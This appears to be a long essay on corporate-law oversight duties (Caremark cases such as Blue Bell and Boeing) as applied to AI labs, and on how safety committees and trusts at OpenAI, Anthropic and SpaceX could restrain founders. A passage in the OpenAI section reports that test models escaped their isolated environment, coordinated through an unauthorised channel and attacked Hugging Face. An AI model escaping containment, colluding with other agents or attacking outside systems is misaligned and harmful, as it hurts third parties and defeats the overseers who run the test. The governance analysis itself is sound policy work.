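*Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) described a board that had done no such work. Since 2009, inspectors had found dripping condensation and other hygiene failures at the plants of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. The company had five positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew about them, but the board's minutes did not mention listeria until after the first recall in February 2015. Directors had heard only that an outside audit "went well".

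Three people died. Blue Bell stopped all production, laid off more than a third of its staff and needed a rescue investment that diluted its shareholders.

Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors pointed out that the company had a sanitation manual, outside auditors and regular government inspections, and the trial judge dismissed the case. Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, reversed the dismissal. He reasoned that these measures showed that managers followed standard rules, but not that the board had any way to find out whether the ice cream was safe. The case later settled for $60 million.

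A few months later, another Delaware judge let a claim proceed against the directors of Clovis Oncology, whose prospects depended on an experimental lung cancer drug. Clovis's board did receive reports on the drug's trial. Shareholders alleged that the reports showed managers inflating the drug's success rate by counting unconfirmed results, which the trial's rules forbade, and that the directors did nothing. Directors of an AI lab could face a similar claim, since labs also decide whether to release a product partly based on tests they run themselves.

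### Boeing's two cases

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that depended on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down.

*In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) describes a board with no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no committee charter that mentioned it. A former director had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" aircraft safety. When the directors approved the 737 MAX, they considered market share but did not discuss safety, according to Kramer Levin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Allows Caremark Claim to Proceed Against Boeing Directors*. The complaint alleged that they also ignored warnings between the two crashes (The D&O Diary, *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion*, 2021).

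The judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed the case against the directors to proceed on both grounds. Boeing received $237.5 million in a settlement. It also created a board committee for aerospace safety, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chief executive and chair.

In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Eight people had minor injuries. Shareholders sued again, but this time Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the case. The new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. In 95 pages of their complaint, the shareholders described reports that directors had received about defective parts, poor records and inexperienced workers, but Zurn considered these "yellow flags" at most. According to one report, workers were still certifying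 manufacturing steps incorrectly, and efforts to stop this had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Because managers were working on the problem, Zurn found that the report did not show that the board had acted in bad faith.

*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, interprets the ruling as a limit on future claims. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose law firm represents Boeing, emphasises that good records of a board's work can defeat a lawsuit. Zurn had a sensible reason to protect boards that ask for a lot of information, because they would ask for less if every report could become evidence against them. But a lab's directors could get the same protection by reading long safety reports every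 month and still approving every release.

*McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty of oversight to officers. The Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a claim against McDonald's former head of human resources over the company's handling of sexual misconduct. According to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, officers must try to set up reporting systems in their own areas and tell the board about red flags. A founder who is also chief executive could therefore breach the duty by hiding a failed safety test from the directors.

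### Why most claims fail

Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win on, and Strine repeated the phrase in *Marchand*. Shareholders must show that directors knew they were neglecting their duty. A poor system, a slow response or even gross negligence is not enough.

Courts also treat breaking the law differently from taking business risks, which the business judgment rule normally protects. Zurn explained that a law gives directors a clear standard to follow, while most business decisions have no clear right answer. A judge looking back at a disaster can't easily tell whether a lawful risk was worth taking at the time.

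*Brewer v. Turner* shows that shareholders can have a stronger case against directors when the company has broken the law. A former lawyer for a bank had warned its parent company's board that the bank's overdraft fees were illegal. The directors allegedly looked for ways to replace the revenue while the bank kept charging the fees. According to The National Law Review, the court let the shareholders' claim proceed even though the board had taken some action.

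Shareholders of the software company SolarWinds sued its directors after hackers used the company's updates to break into thousands of customers' systems. They lost because they had not shown that the directors broke any law or acted in bad faith. The judge treated how much to spend on stopping criminals as a matter of business risk. According to *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026), the Court of Chancery similarly held in *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial* (2026) that directors' duty of oversight covers a company's own compliance, not misconduct by third parties. This limit could be a serious obstacle in AI cases, because many of the feared disasters involve a user committing a crime with a model.

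The warning must also resemble the harm that followed. If directors ignored a test showing that a model could write malicious software, that test would probably not count as a red flag for a biological attack.

### A board that never sees the test results

Suppose an AI lab incorporated in Delaware tests whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The results go to the founder, who is also chief executive. The directors hear about revenue and launch dates, but they never receive the test results or ask for them. A model fails the test, the founder releases it anyway, a user carries out an attack, and lawsuits cost the company $20 billion.

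This situation is close to the one in *Marchand*. The lab may have a published safety policy and outside testers, but Blue Bell also had a manual and auditors. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes a similar comparison for companies that run much of their business through AI agents but whose boards have no system for hearing about the agents' risks. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* advises boards that scattered oversight by operating staff does not satisfy the duty.

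Few labs have publicly described a board committee that would receive such test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on whether they had a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety, and only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25%. A low score does not prove that a board has no system for receiving test results, since it may have one that the company hasn't published.

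The outcome of a lawsuit would depend heavily on what the directors received:

| What reached the board | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and no one had to report anything | The shareholders' best "no system" claim |
| Regular safety reports that left out the failed test | The directors probably win; the officer who hid the result may be liable |
| The failed result, with a plan to add safeguards | The directors probably win, as in Boeing's second case |
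| The failed result, but no law against the release | The directors can argue that they took a business risk |
| The failed result, with advice that the release would be illegal | A strong claim that they knowingly let the company break the law |

Even the first claim could fail. Food safety was both a legal requirement and a commercial concern for Blue Bell, and Stanford Law School notes that Delaware courts have not automatically treated software risks the same way. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided a claim about directors' oversight of AI by May 2026.

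### Recent scholarship on AI

*Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) argues that directors' duty of oversight has become very important but remains poorly defined. Lawsuits now follow, in the paper's words, "virtually every corporate fiasco", so a major AI accident would almost certainly lead to one.

*The Ungovernable Machine* applies the duty to AI systems that can change their own code or training with little human review. It argues that directors could be liable if they approved a design without adequate controls after advisers warned them that it would make the system impossible to monitor. This case is narrow but realistic, because detailed logs and human approval cost money and slow development.

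Matera (2026) stresses in *Algorithmic Oversight* that directors' oversight duty has always depended on information. In a related article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Matera considers companies that use AI to monitor compliance and detect unusual activity. A board that relies on such a system also needs a way to learn when the system is wrong.

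According to Stanford Law School, Helleringer and Möslein go further and suggest that directors may eventually have to use available AI tools before courts will treat their decisions as properly informed. No court has adopted this idea. It also concerns the duty of care, and most directors would owe no damages for breaching that duty.

### When a safety lapse breaks the law

Laws on AI safety could make oversight claims easier by turning some business risks into legal ones. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a lab promised in its framework not to release any model that failed a certain test, and then released one, it could be breaking the law.

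A breach is easier to show when the company's promise is precise. When xAI's framework set numerical limits, a shareholder could have pointed to a failed test as a clear breach. xAI removed those limits in June 2026, so a shareholder would now have to argue that its judgment of the risk was unacceptable. A law of this kind therefore gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises.

Breaking an AI safety law such as SB 53 would not automatically make the directors liable. Stanford Law School treats a breach of SB 53 as one piece of evidence of bad faith. Directors are much easier to accuse of bad faith if they knew about the law and ignored it than if they never heard about it, though in the second case they may still have run the company badly.

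### Suing a board that the founder chose

An oversight claim belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to bring it. Before suing on the company's behalf, a shareholder must ask the board to sue or show that asking would be pointless because at least half the directors could not decide impartially. Directors may be unable to decide impartially because they face a serious risk of liability or are too close to someone who does.

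Loyal directors are unlikely to sue a founder, but strong evidence of their loyalty can help a shareholder sue without their approval. In *Marchand*, the shareholder's claim against Blue Bell's managers depended on whether W.J. Rankin, a director who had worked there for 28 years, could decide impartially whether to sue them. The family that ran the company had given him his first job there, promoted him and helped raise more than $450,000 to name a college building after him. Rankin had once voted against the chief executive, Paul Kruse, on whether Kruse should also be chairman. Strine still doubted that Rankin could be impartial about suing Kruse, reasoning that suing someone is much harder than voting against them.

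The shareholder still needs specific facts like these, because a founder's power to choose directors is not enough. In Boeing's first case, Zurn let shareholders sue the directors but dismissed the claims against the officers, because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to pursue those claims itself. According to Sidley's *Strayed from the Path*, the Court of Chancery has also described Senate Bill 21 as creating a "heightened" presumption that independent directors are disinterested. If judges apply that presumption in these suits too, shareholders will find it harder to disqualify directors who are friends of the founder.

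Directors of a founder-controlled company can still face trial over failures of oversight. In July 2025 Meta's shareholders took an $8 billion claim to trial, perhaps the first Caremark trial to involve a director of a public company, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. They accused Mark Zuckerberg and others of letting Facebook violate a government order on users' privacy. The defendants settled on the second day and later agreed to pay $190 million. The case was stronger than one about a lawful but dangerous product would be, because the shareholders alleged that the company had violated a legal order.

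A merger can also end a shareholder lawsuit. Massey Energy's chief executive allegedly ignored mine safety laws to save money, and 29 miners died in an explosion in 2010. A judge thought the claim against the company's leaders was promising. But when another company bought Massey, its former shareholders lost the right to sue on its behalf, and the Court of Chancery dismissed their case in 2017. A founder could use the same rule by merging a lab into another company they control, which would then own any claim the lab had against the founder.

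### Access to company records

Shareholders need evidence before they can sue. Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025) reports that the judge, Zurn, made Boeing's shareholders write their second complaint using only the records they had obtained from the company by formal request. For their first case, shareholders had received more than 44,100 documents, with over 630,000 pages in total.

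Senate Bill 21 narrowed the records that Delaware companies must give shareholders. These are now usually formal documents, such as the charter, board minutes, papers given to directors and questionnaires about directors' independence. To get anything else, including emails, a shareholder needs a compelling reason and clear and convincing evidence that those records are essential. Texas has also restricted shareholders' access to emails and text messages.

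Shareholders can prove that a board had no system for monitoring safety, because minutes that never mention safety tests are good evidence. They will find it much harder to show that a founder ignored a warning sent by email. The board papers might say only that testing was complete, while the email describing the failure stayed in the founder's inbox.

Bankruptcy can remove this obstacle because a court-appointed trustee then controls the company's files and legal claims. In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, which followed a bankruptcy, the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that directors had ignored warning signs but allowed some of these claims against two officers because of internal communications, according to Sidley (2026). It also allowed the claim that the directors had no adequate reporting system.

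### A controller's own duties

Founders also have limited duties when they vote their shares. In *Sears Hometown* (2024), the board of a retail company wanted to close one of its two businesses. Eddie Lampert, the company's controlling shareholder, thought this would destroy value, so he blocked the plan by using his votes to remove two directors and change the bylaws.

The judge, Travis Laster, ruled that a controller who uses votes to change how a company is run must not harm it knowingly or through gross negligence. Lampert also had to show that he had acted in good faith and used reasonable means to protect the company. He did, but the court later made him pay about $18 million for buying out the other shareholders at an unfair price. A controller may still vote against a change or do nothing.

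If a founder removed directors because they voted to delay a dangerous model, *Sears Hometown* would require the founder to defend the removal as a reasonable way to protect the company, not the public. A founder who sincerely believed that the delay would let a rival take the market might succeed. The defense would be weaker if the founder had refused to look at the failed test, but since Senate Bill 21, a controller no longer owes damages for carelessness alone. The court could still reverse the removal if it acted in time.

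These are Delaware rules. SpaceX's shareholders would have to meet Texas's harder tests for suing.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. They can therefore delay a profitable model to protect the public without having to claim that the delay will benefit shareholders.

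The duty to balance these interests is hard to enforce. The law treats directors as having met it if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that someone of sound judgment could approve. Two reasonable directors could read the same alarming test results and vote differently, and both would probably be protected from liability.

Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over how directors strike the balance. At a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that was about 24,100 shares, which a pension fund could easily afford. Private companies have no such alternative, so shareholders of a private lab worth $500 billion would need $10 billion of stock to sue.

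People harmed by a model cannot sue directors for neglecting the company's stated benefit, because Delaware's statute gives directors no duty to members of the public who have an interest in that benefit. Without this rule, a company with a broad purpose, such as helping humanity, could be sued by almost anyone who disagreed with it. But the rule leaves enforcement to investors, who may want the model released quickly.

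### Who receives the money

When an oversight suit succeeds, the money goes to the company after the shareholders' lawyers take their fees. Boeing received the $237.5 million from its first settlement, and the families of the people who died received none of it. In 2025 Boeing agreed to pay the families $444.5 million under a separate agreement with federal prosecutors.

This also reduces the penalty for a founder with a large stake. If a court ordered a founder who owned 46% of a company to pay it $1 billion, the payment would add about $460 million to the value of the founder's shares, so the net cost would be about $540 million. If insurers paid instead, as they often do in settlements, the founder could profit. Anyone injured by the company's AI model would have to bring a separate claim.

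## Safety committees and trusts at AI companies

A board that answers to shareholders can usually approve a dangerous release without breaching any duty. Some AI companies have therefore given a separate body some power over safety. OpenAI has a safety committee in its nonprofit parent, and Anthropic has a trust that elects most of its directors. OpenAI's committee is the only such body publicly known to have delayed a leading AI model. SpaceX has no comparable body.

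A safety body's power depends on who can appoint and remove its members, what information they receive, which decisions they can block, and who can abolish the body.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal power over its chief executive. The nonprofit controlled the business, investors could not vote on the nonprofit's directors, and the directors chose their own successors.

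On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman, accusing him of not being "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Many employees also stood to profit from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman came back after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

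People still disagree about how much the dispute concerned safety. An outside review attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, responded by citing the review. The two accounts are compatible, because directors need to be able to trust what the chief executive tells them in order to oversee safety.

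OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not run the lab without its staff. The directors also weakened their position by giving employees almost no explanation. A board that dismissed a chief executive for hiding a failed weapons test might keep more of its staff, so the crisis does not prove that every board would lose such a dispute.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that labs set up to restrain the profit motive tend to slide back towards it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for market pressure pushing companies to abandon moral aims. OpenAI's later history partly fits this argument. The company removed its limits on investors' profits, but its nonprofit kept control over safety.

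### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Altman's dismissal and return led OpenAI to start changing its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In October 2025 its business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise nonprofits, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI made about twenty commitments.

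The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, whose board appoints its members. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) contains these terms:

- On safety and security, directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
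- A contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over what the business does about safety and security.
- The committee's chair can attend every board meeting of the business, and receives the information its directors get.
- Only the foundation can appoint the directors of the business.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same terms.

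OpenAI's charter has a rule about the mission that is stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance interests, and few companies have anything like it. A director who voted for a risky release because it would earn $10 billion would violate the charter.

The scope of this rule is unclear. OpenAI has not published the contract behind the approval right or explained which decisions count as "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who opposed the restructuring. But the campaign's earlier *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the restructuring a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal.

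### Who can weaken OpenAI's committee

The foundation controls the business only while it holds a special class of shares, which its directors can give up. They must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up their sole right to appoint the directors of the business. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but the memorandum does not give it a veto. The foundation need only notify the state in advance to change the committee's authority.

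Most of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the board of the business. Two who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking it to confirm that the foundation's powers would survive.

The foundation has a large financial interest in OpenAI's growth because it owns about 26% of the business, a stake worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. If a long delay cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the foundation would lose about $10 billion that it could have spent on charity. Under the mission rule, directors of the business must ignore such losses, but Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

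OpenAI has made the two boards slightly more independent of each other. Kolter sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and observes meetings of the business's board but cannot vote. His appointment appears to meet OpenAI's commitment to have, within a year, a second director who sits only on the foundation's board.

### What the committee has done

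When OpenAI restructured, critics doubted that the nonprofit would ever use its powers. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not answered questions about how it would keep the foundation independent. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business.

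Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, partly answers Weissman. He said the committee had formally requested model delays twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. This is the best public evidence that any lab's safety body has held up a model. Kolter was under oath, but he was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models he meant or how long they were delayed.

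A safety committee usually acts after management has made its decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's safety committee oversees these decisions and can halt a release, but only if it learns about a problem before launch.

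A serious failure in 2026 showed how much can happen before such a decision. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel, and around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. It then took a week to notice that its own models were behind the attack.

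OpenAI has not said publicly whether the committee knew about these warnings. It later said the committee would oversee the investigation. The committee's authority covers model development as well as releases, so it could probably have required OpenAI to stop the test if someone had told it about the warnings. Its power to halt a release would not have helped, because OpenAI had not released these models.

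In addition to the training pauses it ordered that year, OpenAI has since added earlier checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes one review before staff can use a research model and another before the model's release to customers. The company is also introducing safety cases, structured arguments about a model's risks that are based on evidence. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, still called them an "aspirational north star". The new reviews could catch a dangerous model before it reaches the committee. But they are internal procedures, so management may be able to relax them unless the committee's approval right covers such a change.

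The committee consists of part-time directors, and *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that it has its own staff. It therefore depends on OpenAI's employees to find and explain dangers. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

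The committee also judges models against standards that management may not have finished writing. OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached a "Critical" level of danger, and it said in August 2026 that it would add the missing safeguards. By September it had classified its Astra model as Critical for cyberattacks but had not finished the update.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

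Anthropic's trust has no equity to protect. It owns one share, which carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trust has five seats, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed four trustees in October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust
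- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, who now serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders' involvement could have produced trustees who care about the company's mission, or ones reluctant to oppose the founders.

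Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four current trustees built a career in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share offering, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees from other fields can still ask good questions about a model release, but they will need someone to explain the test results.

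*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article by the lawyers who designed the trust, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says the trustees receive advance notice of some important board actions. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether to release a model that came close to a danger threshold. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision and the supporting report to the board and the trust, but the policy did not require the trustees' consent.

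Anthropic's trust cannot halt a release itself, and the company does not expect it to intervene in everyday decisions. It influences the company by choosing directors, such as Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. There is no public record of the trust removing a director or opposing a release. The trustees may never have disagreed with the company, or they may have settled disagreements in private.

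### The founders' 50.1% share

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a second special share, which belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

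The founders can keep these votes while owning very little of Anthropic. Each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, so together they own roughly 10% of the company. Each has also promised to give away 80% of this equity, which would leave the group with about 2%. In the project-choice model of Bebchuk and colleagues, this drop would raise the weight on private benefits from about 9 to about 49, whether the founders prefer caution or speed. Giving the equity away would also reduce their personal profit from a hasty release.

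Anthropic argued in its filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, 2026). The share protects them from investors who might want faster profits. In *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI (2026) accepted that this could protect long-term research, but objected that it concentrates authority over safety in a small group.

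### When the trust and the founders disagree

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes separate powers for the trust and the founders. The table combines these terms with Delaware's ordinary rules on what boards and shareholders decide.

| Decision | The trust's power | The founders' power as shareholders | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Its four directors can order a delay, and it can replace them if they refuse | No vote | The trust, if it acts in time |
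| Merging with another company | Its directors can refuse to approve the merger | They can vote the merger down | Each can block it |
| Changing the charter | Its directors can refuse to propose the change | They can vote the change down | Each can block it |
| Changing the trust's own powers | The trustees can object | They can overrule the trust if employees join them, by Mowshowitz's reading | The founders and employees together |
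| Removing the chief executive | Its directors can dismiss him | No vote | The trust |

Anthropic's founders have a large practical advantage in decisions about releasing a model. Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela is president, so the model goes out unless the board intervenes. Frazier had not seen any explicit rule that release decisions must go to the board. To delay a release, the trust's directors would have to hear about the danger, put a delay on the agenda and vote together. If they would not, the trustees would have to find new directors before the launch.

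The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is vacant. In early October 2026, the trust had filled only three of its four board seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have made the decision if the board had split three to three over a release.

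A merger needs the approval of both the board and holders of a majority of the votes. The founders and the trust's directors could therefore each stop the other from selling Anthropic to a less careful company. Most charter changes also need both approvals.

The trust's powers depend partly on a trust agreement that Anthropic has not published. Anthropic and the lawyers who designed the trust have said that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this a "failsafe" against bad decisions by the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued before the share offering that such a rule could leave the trust with little power, since the public did not know how large the majority had to be.

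The share offering added a class of votes that employees can use only on certain matters. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. This would give Anthropic's staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, employees who wanted him back could help the founders change the trust without threatening to resign. The rule also protects Anthropic from trustees who use their power badly, but it leaves the trust weakest when the founders and staff agree on a mistaken decision.

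If enough founders leave, their special share ends and the trust keeps its board majority. The trustees would then have more control over Anthropic than anyone else.

### Meta, Google and Microsoft

Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts and has no power to delay a new version of Meta's AI. Meta chose the board's first co-chairs and funds it through an irrevocable trust. The board's rulings on individual posts are binding, and it has made Meta restore or remove many of them. Its advice on wider policy is not binding, so when Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the board could only criticise the company afterwards for announcing the changes hastily.

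On 26 March 2019, Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics. It dissolved the council nine days later, before its first meeting. By then, one member had resigned, and more than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. James led the conservative Heritage Foundation. The council could only give advice, and Google could abolish it without asking anyone.

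Microsoft relies on internal bodies, including a committee called Aether that advises its leaders on difficult uses of AI. Eric Horvitz, who helped lead that work, said in 2018 that Microsoft had given up "significant sales" because of the committee's advice. Microsoft also set up a joint safety board with OpenAI to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 with users in India without that board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. Aether's influence depended on Microsoft's leaders accepting its advice, and the joint board could not stop a test that nobody had brought to it.

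### SpaceX's board committees

SpaceX planned two board committees when it listed its shares, and neither's stated duties included AI safety. The audit committee oversees the accounts, the auditors and legal compliance. The compensation and nominating committee handles executive pay and recommends new directors. The full board, which Musk chairs, oversees the company's most significant risks, while managers assess and deal with them.

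Some AI problems could still come before the audit committee as matters of legal compliance, for example if xAI broke California's AI safety law. But none of the duties SpaceX listed for the committee would cover a release that was dangerous but lawful.

The directors on these committees come mostly from venture capital. Randy Glein and Steve Jurvetson were the audit committee's first members, and Jurvetson had spent 11 years on Tesla's board. Ira Ehrenpreis, a current Tesla director, chairs the compensation committee, which also includes Antonio Gracias and Luke Nosek. Nosek was a director of the AI lab DeepMind before Google bought it. SpaceX classed Gracias as not independent, but an exemption for controlled companies lets him serve on the compensation committee.

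SpaceX's board could set up an AI safety committee without changing the charter. The committee could ask to see Grok's test results before each release, which would be an improvement even if it had no veto. But Musk has enough votes to replace any SpaceX director who joined it, whereas Altman cannot remove Kolter on his own and Amodei cannot remove a director whom Anthropic's trust elected.

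## How to design a safety board that a controlling founder cannot override

A safety board cannot restrain a founder who can dismiss its members, keep test results from them or abolish the board. The main published proposals cover independent members and access to information in detail, but contain much less about a founder who can rewrite the company's charter.

### The main proposals

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out the choices a company faces when it creates one. Under a controlling founder, the most important choice is whether the board is internal or external. Members of an internal board are employees, so they can get information more easily, but management can disband the board and make work difficult for members who object. An external board is a separate legal entity, and its contract with the company can make its decisions binding.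 Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept an external board, because it would reduce the company's power.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed a different remedy, based on the "three lines" model that many banks use. The staff who build products are the first line, and the risk specialists who advise and challenge them are the second. Internal auditors are the third and report directly to the board of directors. A chief risk officer tells the directors how dangerous a model is, while the chief auditor tells them how far to trust that assessment. This helps part-time directors who otherwise know only what executives tell them, but not if the founder chose those directors and they would rather not act. A later paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), covers practical choices such as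 how often to audit and how to balance the auditors' independence against the protection of secrets.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, go further and propose a supervisor inside each lab with the power to stop three things:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting AI agents operate outside an isolated test environment.

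The supervisor's team would have the same access as employees, but their pay would come from a fund that all participating labs contribute to. They would take a concern first to a named senior person, then to the lab's board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have a stake in the idea.

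Under the proposed design, only the independent body could extend an emergency stop, but under its draft terms it would not evaluate models. It would need its own technical staff, or advice from someone who has them, to decide sensibly whether a model should stay on hold.

Evaluators could also come from the government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used or released. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that neither lab has said who outside the company could stop anything.

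### What the board would need

**Appointment and removal.** Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee choose the first members, who then choose their successors. They would allow removal only by a special majority and for a specific reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never for an unwelcome decision. The first appointments matter most, because if the founder picks friends, those friends will probably choose their own friends as successors. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a useful test of independence, which is to ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

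A company can withhold test results from its safety board, send them late or bury them in long documents. The board therefore needs the original results and the right to question staff without their managers present. It may also need access to the model itself. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models, warned that without deeper access, outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about whether humans can keep control of a model.

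The board's veto should be defined by a list of triggers written in advance. If it instead covers "unsafe" models, the founder has more room to argue that a particular model is safe. The list should include tests and internal use as well as releases, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had not been released. The company should also need the board's approval before it goes ahead. If it may proceed unless the board objects, the founder gains by keeping the board uninformed.

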